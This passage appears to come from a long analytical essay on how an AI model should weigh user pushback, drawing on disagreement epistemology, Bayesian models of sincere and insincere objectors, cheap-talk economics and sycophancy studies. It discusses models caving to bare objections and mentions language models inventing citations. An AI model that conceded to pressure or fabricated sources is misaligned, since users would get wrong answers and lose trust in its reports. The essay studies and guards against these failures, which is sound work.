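Reasons can still be evidence when the person giving them is insincere, but they can mislead if they were selected to support a conclusion. In *The Bottom Line*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a clever arguer who works for whichever of two box owners pays more, and who concludes that the higher bidder's box contains a diamond. The conclusion shows only who made the higher bid. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks what to do when the arguer truthfully adds that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The stamp is evidence, but with enough signs to choose from, the arguer could make a case for either box without lying.

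His example with a coin shows how large the effect can be. The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. He flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If he was always going to report those three flips, however they landed, the odds are now 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If he instead reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against. The listener therefore has to consider why he reported those flips as well as what he reported.

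The same thing can happen when a user argues with an assistant about research. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.5 that a supplement improves sleep. It knows that five trials have been run, but not what they found. Each trial had a 60 per cent chance of a favourable result if the supplement works and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. The user says the assistant is too sceptical and accurately describes one favourable trial.

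| How the user chose what to send | Chance of this message if the supplement works | Chance if it does not | Assistant's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked one trial at random and would have described any result | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Read all five and would have sent one favourable trial if there was one | 99% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Read all five and sent every favourable trial | 8% | 41% | 0.16 |

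The trial is equally genuine in every row, but in the last row it should make the assistant less confident that the supplement works, because the other four trials must have gone badly. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky writes that a listener's confidence should rise with each good point a one-sided arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows that no more points are coming.

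Psychologists call it the weak evidence effect when a weak argument for a conclusion makes people believe the conclusion less. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied it in 723 people with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One tries to convince a judge that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other that they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. If the first contestant shows a 6-inch stick, it is weak evidence for the higher average, but it also suggests that the contestant had nothing longer to show.

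The participants first said which sticks they expected the contestants to show, and then acted as judges. About two-thirds expected contestants to start with their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the rest the average was 50.1, so the weak stick had almost no effect. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. But the results fit the idea that weak evidence backfires when listeners expect a speaker to present the best evidence available.

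The economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) takes this reasoning to its limit with a model in which buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Suppose a certificate scores a product from 1 to 5, and the salesman can show or withhold it but not forge it. If buyers took silence to mean an average score of 3, salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. Silence would then mean an average of 2, so a salesman with a 3 would show his as well. That would lower the average again, so a salesman with a 2 would show his too. Buyers can therefore conclude that anyone who stays silent has a 1.

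This argument works only if buyers know that the salesman has a certificate, that he loses nothing by showing it, and that he wants them to think well of the product. These conditions sometimes hold for an assistant's users. If a tenant in a dispute with her landlord quotes two pages of a three-page contract, she presumably has the third, and the assistant could reasonably ask what it says. But a user who mentions one sleep trial may have read only one. If so, an assistant that assumed the user was hiding unfavorable trials would be wrong.

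Suspicion can also hurt the person under suspicion. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who runs one test in public and can then run others in private, showing only the results they like. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many private tests the sender could run, and the sender stands to gain by hiding results, the sender does worse than if they could have committed to the public test alone. A user who has nothing to hide but cannot prove it may be at a similar disadvantage.

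Yudkowsky warns against overcorrecting by dismissing every unwelcome argument as selective. If you already know a subject well, you have probably accounted for your own side's best evidence, so you have no reason to imagine there is more. For example, an assistant has probably encountered the main arguments for and against statins in its training data, so it can compare a study the user chose with others it knows. It cannot make this comparison for a user's family quarrel or employment dispute, because everything it knows about the dispute comes from one party.

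Selective reporting doesn't weaken a valid proof, because no omitted fact could make the proof invalid. The same is true of the user's remark about the missing minus sign. Even if the user noticed six things that the assistant did well and mentioned none of them, the sign would still be missing.

### Citations the assistant cannot open

Until the assistant can read a cited source, the citation is closer to an opinion than to a reason. Suppose a user writes, "That's wrong, see this 2024 trial," and the link does not load. The assistant has learned only that the user says a trial exists and contradicts its answer. Kelly's remark about beliefs standing in for evidence applies here. If the user has read the trial and sincerely believes that it refutes the assistant, that belief counts as some evidence while the trial is unavailable. If the user is pretending, there is no such belief to stand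 in for the trial, and the trial itself may not exist.

A comment under Yudkowsky's post describes a similar case, in which a blogger with a record of careful articles about drugs announces that a new one is excellent, but the page with the details returns an error. The commenter would believe the blogger for now, but would think less of the drug and trust the blogger less in future if the page turned out to be an April Fools' joke. This is sensible when you know the writer's record, but an anonymous user has no such record, and anyone can invent a citation in seconds. Some of the simulated patients who pressed for scans and antibiotics did invent citations.

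An assistant may be able to check part of the claim without the page. It might already know the trial, or know that the journal closed before 2024. Not recognising the trial is weaker evidence that it is fake, because the trial could be too recent or obscure to be in the training data. If the page did load, the assistant could see whether the user had described the trial correctly, but not how many unfavourable trials the user had skipped to find it.

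Users can also paste in the text of a source. If the text is a proof, the assistant can check each step, so it doesn't matter whether the paper it supposedly came from exists. If the text is a table of trial results, the assistant can check that the percentages add up, but it has only the user's word that the trial took place.

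## How far should an assistant move when the user may be insincere?

When a user gives no reasons, or cites something the assistant cannot open, the assistant has to decide how much weight to give the bare objection. According to a principle Christensen calls Revision, if you are confident of a claim and someone equally confident denies it, you should move towards them to the extent that you have strong reasons, independent of the dispute, to think them sincere, well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly. He adds that nobody on either side of the debate has a formula for how far to move. One can be written for a user who says only "That's wrong", but it needs numbers that an assistant may not have.

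### A model of the bare objection

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "pressure" messages, which assert disagreement without adding information, from "evidence" messages, which add some. The model here covers only pressure messages.

Suppose a proportion s of an assistant's users are sincere. A sincere user judges each answer correctly with probability r and objects if it seems wrong. An insincere user objects to every answer.

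If the assistant is wrong, the sincere users who spot the mistake will object, and so will all the insincere ones. The probability of an objection is s·r + (1 − s). If the assistant is right, it will hear from the sincere users who have slipped up and, again, from all the insincere ones, so the probability is s(1 − r) + (1 − s). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the objection is if the assistant is wrong than if it is right:

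likelihood ratio = [s·r + (1 − s)] / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)]

To update, the assistant converts its credence to odds and divides them by this ratio. Suppose its credence is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and sincere users are also right 90 per cent of the time. If every user is sincere, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds fall to 1 to 1 and the credence to 0.5, as the equal weight view requires. If half the users are sincere, the ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the credence falls only to 0.84.

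| Sincere users | Likelihood ratio | New credence | New credence if sincere users are never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The figure of 0.84 can be understood as a weighted average. Half the users are sincere, but they object to only 18 per cent of answers, while insincere users object to all of them. About 85 per cent of objections are therefore insincere. The assistant should stay at 0.9 if the objection is insincere and drop to 0.5 if it comes from a sincere peer. Weighting these values by 85 and 15 per cent gives 0.84.

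The last column of the table shows that users' expertise can strengthen the evidence from an objection only up to a limit. Better judgment makes sincere users more likely to object when the assistant is wrong and less likely to when it is right, but insincere users object either way. Even if every sincere user is infallible (r = 1), the ratio only reaches 1/(1 − s). If half the users are sincere, the ratio can't exceed 2, so a bare objection can at most halve the odds that the assistant is right.

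An objection would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to lower an assistant's credence from 0.99 to 0.5, so at least about 99 per cent of its users would have to be sincere. As a rule of thumb, a bare objection can make a confident assistant undecided only if the user is no more likely to be pretending than the assistant is to be wrong.

The cap depends on insincere users being able to send the same message whatever the truth. They can't do this with "You dropped the minus sign in line 3", because the assistant can check line 3. An objection with a checkable reason can therefore move the assistant much further than the cap allows, even if it comes from the same user.

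Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal, and relaxing them changes the result in opposite directions. If half the users are insincere but they object to only one answer in ten, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 5 and the new credence is 0.64. Most sincere users, however, probably don't check every answer. If 90 per cent of users are sincere but only a tenth of them check, the new credence is 0.84 instead of 0.65. The assistant needs to know what share of the people who object are sincere, which may be very different from the share of all its users who are.

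*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats Bayesian updating, the method used here, as a standard for judging whether a change of answer is warranted. It notes that the quantities are usually unknown in ordinary conversation, and it offers no universal rule. The hardest number in the model to estimate is probably s, which may change once users learn how the assistant responds. Being unsure of s is less of a problem, because an assistant that thinks s is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 can use the average, 0.5, for the first objection and get the right result.

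### Claims that look too wrong to be sincere

So far, the model gives every objection the same chance of being sincere, which isn't how people usually reason. In Christensen's extreme version of the bill case, the friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you can remain almost as confident in your answer of $43 as you were before. You might also suspect that the friend is joking.

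Christensen's explanation for why you can dismiss your friend's answer of $450 depends on the kind of method each of you used. He says that checking whether a share exceeds the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that you have no reason to think your friend made that check. Arguing instead that your friend must have made a mistake because $450 is obviously wrong looks like the kind of reasoning that Independence forbids.

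His 2011 paper has a less absurd example. You work out the bill on paper, check it, and redo it several times on a calculator, getting $43 each time. Your friend then says $45. You saw her writing figures and pressing buttons too, and she assures you that she was just as careful. Two people this careful would almost never get different answers, so something strange has probably happened. She may be joking, or so drunk that she only went through the motions of checking.

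You can rule out most such explanations for yourself but not for her, because you have what Christensen, borrowing Lackey's term, calls "personal information" about yourself. In *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (2008), Lackey argues that the force of a disagreement depends on both this information and how well justified your belief was. Her examples concern health and alertness. I may know that I am not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, but not know this about you. Christensen extends the idea to sincerity.

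The extension suits an assistant better than the original examples do. An assistant can usually tell that nobody has instructed it to give false answers for fun, but it may not be able to rule out a malfunction. Christensen notes that a person whose reasoning is distorted usually has signs of it, such as dizziness or a memory of taking drugs, whereas a language model that invents a citation may have no comparable warning.

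### Does this let an assistant dismiss any critic?

Everyone has personal information that their critics lack. Besong argues in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that if such information always breaks the tie in your favour when you are justifiably confident, it licenses dogmatism. He adapts a well-known example in which Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat. Keith recognises him as his student Tom Grabit and calls out "Tom", and the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence then says that Tom has an identical twin and had told him he would be at a conference thousands of miles away.

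Keith had good reason to be very confident, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. He should still become less confident that he saw Tom. Besong contrasts Lackey's position with a weaker one that the philosopher Michael Bergmann defends, on which personal information breaks the tie only when the most rational response is to think the other person mistaken. Besong finds this more plausible, but complains that it doesn't explain when that response is the most rational one. (He allows that Lackey may hold the weaker view too.)

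When a user disagrees, the assistant should compare how often people pretend to disagree with how often sincere people disagree by mistake. Suppose the assistant and its sincere users are each right about simple sums 99.99 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of users are insincere and always object. If a million users each ask for one sum, all 10,000 insincere users object, but only about 198 of the 990,000 sincere users do, half because the assistant is wrong and half because they are. About 98 per cent of the objections are therefore insincere, and an assistant that receives one should remain about 99 per cent confident in its answer.

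Suppose instead that the sums are harder, so that the assistant and its sincere users are each right only 90 per cent of the time. About 178,000 sincere users now object, along with the same 10,000 insincere ones. Only about 5 per cent of the objections are insincere, so the assistant should lower its confidence in its answer to 0.52. The assistant has the same personal information in both cases, but that information makes much more difference to its confidence when honest disagreement is rare.

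This also explains why Keith cannot dismiss Terence. Honest people often misidentify someone they have glimpsed, and colleagues rarely invent a twin. Terence has also given a reason Keith can look into.

The reply only partly resolves Besong's worry, because an assistant can overestimate its own reliability. If it and its sincere users are each right 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 99.99, an objection should lower its confidence to 0.92. At 99 per cent, its confidence should fall to 0.67. An assistant that mistakes 99 per cent for 99.99 will therefore dismiss objections that should make it seriously doubt its answer. A long record of checked sums could justify the higher figure, but an answer's seeming obvious could not.

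### Hard and contested questions

Christensen denies that his treatment of easy sums carries over to controversial subjects. Beliefs like 2 + 2 = 4 are special partly because people virtually never disagree about them. The model supports this view as long as few users are insincere.

| The assistant and sincere users are each right | New credence if 1% of users are insincere | New credence if 50% are insincere |
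|---|---|---|
| 99.99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
| 90% of the time | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 70% of the time | 0.50 | 0.64 |

On questions that the assistant and its users each get right 70 per cent of the time, sincere disagreement is so common that having 1 per cent of users be insincere barely affects how far the assistant should move. If half the users are insincere, the assistant can stay much closer to its own answer. That discount depends on how many users are insincere, not on how wrong a particular objection looks, so the assistant should discount a correct objection by the same amount.

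In *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement*, Vavova (2013) argues that being rationally very confident doesn't exempt a belief from the pressure of disagreement, and that what justifies low confidence also makes disagreement less significant. Such factors include how hard the evidence is to evaluate and what you already expected your peers to think. Similarly, when all users in the model are sincere, an objection lowers an assistant's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 on the easier questions, but only from 0.7 to 0.5 on the harder ones, because the assistant was already allowing for a mistake.

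A contested question may have no usable value for r. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong often disagree about many related moral and factual questions too, so they may not agree on a record to judge each other by. Elga suggests that once they set the disputed issues aside, there may be no fact about how reliable one person should think the other is. Christensen is less sure, because one may still know that the other is intelligent, familiar with the arguments and honest. An assistant may not know these things about a stranger.

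Insincere answers given to support a party seem to explain only part of the partisan gap in surveys, so an assistant that assumed its political critics were pretending would probably be wrong about most of them. An assistant might also be most tempted in politics to assume that a view is insincere because it finds the view absurd.

Even an objection that carries no information may prompt the assistant to recheck a hard question, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when rechecking improves accuracy. Let a be the accuracy of a model's first answers, c the proportion of wrong answers it corrects after pushback, and k the proportion of right answers it abandons. Accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak, so it rises only if a is below c/(c + k).

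The rule assumes that the model faces pushback on every answer, right or wrong, as it would from insincere users. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the small model Qwen3-4B got 85.9 per cent right at first. That was below its break-even point of 93.2 per cent when it could write full replies, so pushback helped. OLMo-2 7B started at 76.6 per cent, slightly above its break-even point of 74.2 per cent, and lost an estimated 1.2 points, although the margin of error includes a small gain.

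The pushback carried no information about which of Qwen3-4B's answers were wrong, so the improvement must have come from the model's second attempt. An assistant can gain much less from rechecking where it is already very accurate. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, pushback helps only if the model's chance of correcting a wrong answer is about 10,000 times its chance of abandoning a right one.

### Does suspecting a joke breach Independence?

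The calculation for simple sums uses only how reliable the two sides generally are and how many users pretend, not the disputed sum or either answer to it. Christensen similarly points out that, in the case of the carefully checked bill, you could have worked out how to respond to a disagreement before seeing the bill. He concludes that you can suspect your friend of joking without violating Independence.

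Ernest Sosa objects that you have no independent reason to think less of your friend here, because only the disagreement counts against her. Lackey also thinks that a downgrade made in response to a disagreement cannot be independent of it. Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, suggests that they and Christensen may largely be talking past each other. The disagreement triggers the downgrade, but something you knew beforehand justifies it, and the word "independent" doesn't settle which of these matters.

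Christensen's reading seems more useful for an assistant, because developers could apply it in advance. If they had the data to support it, they could decide before the assistant saw any sums that a bare objection to a two-digit multiplication is 98 per cent likely to be insincere. The assistant would then respond the same way whether it had answered 408 or 418. It could not reason that, because the answer is 408, a user who says 418 must be joking.

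In the example with a million users, about 100 of the 10,198 objections are correct, and an assistant that always kept its answer would leave all of those mistakes uncorrected. That is a good trade-off for simple sums, as long as the figures are right.

The extreme bill case is harder to handle in advance, because you have to look at the bill to see that $450 exceeds it. A developer could make a separate category for answers that fail an elementary check. But if the categories keep getting finer, one could end up being "answers that contradict my working", which would bring back everything Independence is supposed to exclude. One safeguard would be to use a category only if there is a record of how often objections in it have turned out to be correct.

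A user can also dispute the assistant's general reliability. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded, and that Elvis has told him only people in foil hats can think straight. If you set aside everything he disputes, you may have no independent reason left to think yourself more reliable than he is. If standing firm required such a reason, you would have to conciliate. Christensen instead holds that you need to move only insofar as you have good independent reasons to think the other person is as well placed as you are, and this man has supplied none.

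A user could tell an assistant that all its training data is corrupt, including everything it knows about its own accuracy. On Christensen's version of conciliationism, the assistant would not have to give that user's view the weight of a peer's. This matters when users may be insincere, because someone who is pretending can easily deny everything at once.

### How firmly the assistant holds its estimates

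Two estimates of reliability can be equal even though one rests on years of results and the other on a guess. Worsnip calls an estimate resilient if new evidence would do little to change it. Your net resilience is how much more resilient your estimate of your own reliability is than your estimate of the other person's.

In one of Worsnip's examples, you meet a philosopher called David at a conference and assume he is about as reliable as you are. He then tells you that a race of disguised lizards runs the US government. You know little about David, so your net resilience is high, and you should change your opinion of him rather than of the government. In another example, you and your friend Cat disagree by a dollar over what someone owes for dinner. You have seen Cat do many such sums, so your net resilience is low, and you should become less confident of your answer. Worsnip thinks most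 disputes fall somewhere in between, so you should somewhat change both your opinion of the other person and your confidence in your own view.

If an assistant has extensive test results on its own reliability and is talking to an anonymous user, its net resilience would be high. On Worsnip's view, it could stay fairly confident just because it knows so little about the user, even if its best guess was that the user was as reliable as it was.

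Roger White disagrees. In an example of his that Worsnip adapts, you know that you are right 90 per cent of the time. Your critic is right 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the time, and you have no idea which. You would disagree 22, 18 or 14 per cent of the time respectively, so a disagreement is some evidence that your critic is less reliable, and your estimate of the critic's reliability should fall from 90 to about 89 per cent. White accepts this but says that your credence in your own answer should still fall to 0.5, because you began by thinking that either of you was equally likely to be wrong.

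Worsnip replies that it makes no sense to keep using the old estimate once the disagreement has shown it to be too high. But the calculation supports White. Averaged over the three possibilities, there is a 9 per cent chance that you are right and your critic is wrong, and a 9 per cent chance of the reverse, so once you learn that you disagree, the two are equally likely. The lower estimate of your critic's general reliability already reflects the possibility that they are wrong this time, so using it to favour your own answer would count the same disagreement twice.

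You still shouldn't take David seriously when he says that lizards run the government. You are almost never wrong about that, so even if very few strangers are deluded or joking about it, that happens more often than you make a mistake. You and David were only roughly equal to begin with, which isn't close enough when mistakes are this rare. In the example of simple sums, the assistant is right 99.99 per cent of the time, and about 99 per cent of users accept a correct answer. Users therefore wrongly reject a correct answer about a hundred times as often as the assistant gives a wrong one.

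Resilience does matter once disagreements accumulate. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. You have good reason to think that your almanac is 98 per cent accurate, as are 99 per cent of other people's. The remaining 1 per cent come from a terrible publisher and are almost always wrong. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours once, your confidence in yours on that fact should drop a lot, to about 0.6 if the claim is simply true or false. If it contradicts yours on 17 unrelated facts, you can be nearly certain that it is one of the bad ones, and you should go back to trusting yours, even on the first fact.

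An assistant should give less weight to a user's objection if the user also objects to its other answers. Suppose that 90 per cent of users are sincere, that the rest object to everything, and that sincere users and the assistant are each right 90 per cent of the time. After one objection, the assistant's credence in its first answer should fall from 0.9 to 0.65. If the user then objects to its answer to an unrelated question, its credence in the first answer should rise to 0.81, and after a third objection, on another unrelated question, to 0.88. By then there is about a 95 per cent chance that the user is insincere.

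This works only if the questions are unrelated. An assistant that has misunderstood a tax rule may get three questions about it wrong, and an honest accountant would disagree with all three answers. Christensen also requires you to think the stranger is more likely than you to be hopelessly unreliable. An assistant might meet this condition for arithmetic but not for the history of a small village.

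An assistant that suspects a user of pretending should not lower its estimate of the user's competence. As Worsnip notes in a footnote, the possibility that someone is joking or lying should reduce your trust in what they say, not in what they believe. If the assistant later has good reason to think the user is serious, it should give the user's expertise full weight.

Comesaña's *Conciliation and Peer-Demotion in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (2012) distinguishes the conciliatory approach, on which you should always move in proportion to your prior trust in the other person, from the nonconciliatory approach, on which you need not move that far in some disagreements. An assistant that reasons in this way is still conciliating, though it can look nonconciliatory when it stays at 0.99 after a user objects to a simple sum. It expected in advance that a user who objected to such a sum would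 probably be pretending, so its response is in line with its prior trust.

### Evidence that only one side has

Kotilainen (2021), in *Begging the Question Against a Peer?*, questions whether private evidence can break a tie. On what Kotilainen calls a dialectical conception of justification, you have to be able to defend a belief to other people without begging the question. Private evidence does not help with this, because if an assistant tells a user, "I know that I am not joking, but you might be," the user can say the same to the assistant.

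This is a good objection to an assistant that relies only on its knowledge of itself. It is less of a problem for the model because anyone could in principle inspect the evidence for r and s. If a company had a reliable record of how many objections to simple sums were insincere, the assistant could cite it to the user. No such record currently exists, so the assistant would be asking the user to accept a guess.

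Some of the relevant evidence will stay private even with good records. Suppose half an assistant's users are sincere, and one of them objects to an answer that the assistant gives a credence of 0.9. She is also right 90 per cent of the time. She knows she is sincere, so she should think it equally likely that the assistant is right or wrong. The assistant doesn't know this, so it should lower its credence only to 0.84. Neither has made a mistake, and she can't resolve the difference by saying she is serious, because someone pretending could say the same.

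Kotilainen does not think that the dialectical conception vindicates conciliationism. In many disputes, the two sides can share a large body of evidence that would eventually settle the matter, even though appealing to it would breach Independence. For example, when a user disputes that 17 × 24 is 408, the assistant can point out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which add up to 408. The user can check each step, and neither has to decide whether the other is joking.

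## What makes an updating policy exploitable rather than rational?

Suppose two assistants each have a credence of 0.9 in an answer, and half their users are insincere and object to everything. A calibrated assistant knows this about its users, so when one writes "That's wrong", it drops to 0.84. A credulous assistant treats every user as a sincere peer and drops to 0.5. An insincere user can influence either assistant, so openness to influence can't be all that is wrong with the credulous assistant's policy.

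An updating policy is a rule, fixed in advance, for what an assistant will believe or answer after each message it could receive. The policy is exploitable if a user can push the result in a chosen direction, on average over many conversations, with messages they could send whatever the truth is. For example, a user can send "That's wrong" after a right answer or a wrong one, with the same effect. The assistant can check a more specific objection, such as "You dropped the minus sign in line 3", so that doesn't count. The size of the average push is a natural measure of how exploitable the policy is.

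### The average-credence test

A rational assistant's credence before hearing from its users should equal its average credence afterward. If it expected to end its conversations less confident than it began them, it would already have reason to be less confident. The average has to include users who don't object, because their silence is mild evidence that the answer is right.

The table shows 1,000 conversations in which the assistant's answer is right 900 times. Half the users are sincere and judge answers correctly 90 per cent of the time.

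| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Calibrated assistant's credence | Credulous assistant's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User objects (590) | 495 | 95 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| User stays silent (410) | 405 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average | | | 0.90 | 0.70 |

All 500 insincere users object, as do 45 sincere users who have spotted a mistake and 45 who have made one themselves. The calibrated assistant's average confidence ends at 0.90, where it began. The credulous assistant's average falls by 0.20 to 0.70, although its answers are right exactly as often as before and no evidence justifies the drop.

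If every user were sincere, only 180 of the 1,000 would object, and the credulous assistant's average would also be 0.90. The same policy can therefore be rational with one set of users and exploitable with another. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves much more generally that if there are finitely many possibilities and you rule none out, any pattern of belief changes is consistent with Bayes' rule, given some view of how the signals you receive arise. Your average credence is guaranteed to stay the same only if that view is correct. The credulous assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly but to a false picture of its users, so telling it to reason more carefully would not help.

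Tests of internal consistency can miss an exploitable updating policy. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model for a probability in three versions of a prompt: one with no outside opinion, one with an unnamed person's prediction, and one where the user makes the same prediction. It counts any extra movement when the prediction is the user's as sycophancy. This comparison is useful because it requires neither the right answer nor the proportion of users who are sincere. *BASIL* also compares the model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. But an assistant that overestimated its users' honesty could be consistent with its own estimates and still drift toward what insincere users say.

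Economists apply similar tests to people. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that a rational person's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as the person becomes more certain. They found about 20 per cent too much movement in more than three thousand forecasters' predictions about geopolitical events. They note that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome. A user who wants a concession is trying to cause that kind of drift, so the plain average change in belief is probably the better guide for pushback.

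A researcher who runs this test by sending scripted pushback after every answer removes the cases in which users say nothing, so even the calibrated assistant would average 0.84. A small drop in such an experiment is therefore not evidence of irrationality. A drop to 0.5 would mean that the assistant had treated almost everyone as a sincere peer.

### Why free messages lose their value

"That's wrong" is cheap talk, a message that can be sent without penalty and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. It shows that, under certain assumptions, messages convey more when the two want similar things.

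Suppose a college's assistant cannot judge essays itself, so it asks students what their essays are worth out of 100. Each student knows what her essay is worth, all marks are equally likely, and the assistant wants to give the correct mark. If the students wanted that too, they could tell the truth. But suppose each student wants ten points more than she deserves. If the assistant believed the students, they would all add ten points, and if it subtracted ten, they would add twenty.

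The assistant can't rely on exact reports from students who want 10 points more than they deserve, but these students can still reveal whether they deserve more or less than 30. The assistant can then give 65 or 15, the averages for those two groups. A student who deserves exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 points from either mark, so she gains nothing by lying. Those who deserve less prefer 15, and those who deserve more prefer 65. If students want 25 points more than they deserve, the assistant can learn nothing from what they say.

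These figures follow from a version of the model in Wolitzky's (2024) *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course. Wolitzky also describes the extreme case of a sender who always wants the receiver to say yes, and whose messages therefore can't be informative. A customer who wants a refund whether or not the shop owes it is such a sender. An unsupported objection from this customer counts as evidence only because other people who want the right answer send the same words.

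Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" outcome, in which messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them. This can happen even when both sides want the same thing. If an assistant ignores all objections, its users have no reason to object carefully, and if they object carelessly, the assistant is right to ignore their objections. Distrust can therefore sustain itself even when everyone is honest.

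In the standard model, the sender knows the truth. The journalist who tells an assistant that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch* knows that she didn't, but a user who objects for fun may not know whether the answer is right. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) extend the model to a sender who knows no more than the receiver. They have in mind the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who pays no attention to whether a statement is true.

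Some unverified messages are riskier to fake than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to information that people can withhold but not fake. A citation that the assistant cannot open probably falls between the two, since a user who invents one risks exposure if the assistant can later check it.

### Influence without drift

Even a perfectly rational listener can be influenced. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

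A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions for every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge thinks each of these 60 people is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts them all, even though she knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

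Her beliefs still pass the average-credence test, because she gives guilt a credence of 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40, which averages 0.3. The prosecutor has changed how often she convicts without changing her average credence in guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that rationality places no other restriction on how her beliefs are distributed.

The same arithmetic limits how often a rational assistant can concede. Suppose an assistant starts with a credence of 0.9 in its answer and concedes when that credence falls to 0.5 or below. It can concede in at most 20 per cent of conversations, which is twice as often as it expects to be wrong. If it conceded more often, its average final credence would be below 0.9 even if it became certain of its answer in every other conversation. The credulous assistant exceeds this limit, falling to 0.5 in 59 per cent of conversations.

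The prosecutor's reports persuade the judge because she knows how he investigated and that he cannot lie about the result. A user who pretends to disagree, by contrast, can describe a convincing test, skip it, and report whatever outcome suits them. If the assistant cannot check, the report is cheap talk again.

### What credulous listeners do to the language

When everyone in a cheap-talk game is rational, the receiver allows for the sender's motives, so attempts at deception don't, on average, push the receiver's decisions in either direction. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows how this changes when some receivers believe whatever they hear.

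One of their examples is a financial analyst who recommends shares to investors. Suppose a share is worth 100 and the analyst wants investors to value it at 110 on average. If half of them are credulous, he says 120. The credulous half believe him, while the others know how much he exaggerates and work out that the true value is 100, so the average is 110. If only a quarter were credulous, he would have to say 140.

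The exaggeration also hurts honest speakers. If an analyst truthfully said 100, the sophisticated investors would conclude that the share was worth only 80. Assistants that give in to emphatic users could have a similar effect. If users learn to write "That's completely wrong, and three professors agree with me", then "I think that may be wrong" will barely sound like an objection.

The comparison is limited because Kartik and colleagues assume that speakers can always exaggerate more. When claims have a ceiling, listeners can no longer fully decode the highest ones. A bare "That's wrong" is already at the ceiling, so an assistant can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting a known amount.

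### When users adapt

The argument so far assumes a fixed proportion of insincere users, but that proportion is likely to grow if insincere objections succeed. Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 refund requests, 100 of them wrongly. All 100 customers who were wrongly refused object, and so do 90 of the 900 who have no valid claim. About 53 per cent of the objections are justified, so an assistant that concedes whenever an objection is more likely to be right than wrong refunds everyone who objects.

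Word spreads, and the next month 300 customers without a valid claim object, so only 25 per cent of objections are justified. If the assistant updates rationally, it stops paying. The 100 customers with valid claims now get nothing, although they have behaved as before. The pretenders might then stop objecting until the assistant starts paying again.

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues study this kind of adaptation. In their example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, so it uses the number of books to select applicants. Parents respond by filling their attics with books that nobody reads. In their model, a decision-maker publishes a rule, and people then change their details if they would gain more than they lose by doing so.

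A decision-maker can sometimes anticipate this by setting a higher bar. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 50 books, and parents would buy up to 40 to get a place. A bar of 50 would admit children from homes that started with as few as 10, so the school could set the bar at 90 instead. It would then admit only children from homes that started with at least 50, though some of these families would have to buy 40 books they don't need.

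The higher bar works because books cost money. Messages are free, so an assistant that demanded five objections instead of one would only make users type "That's wrong" five times. Doing so takes some time, but this favours the users who most want a concession, and they may not be the ones who are right. The simulated patients in SycoEval-EM pressed their requests for ten exchanges even though nothing was wrong with them.

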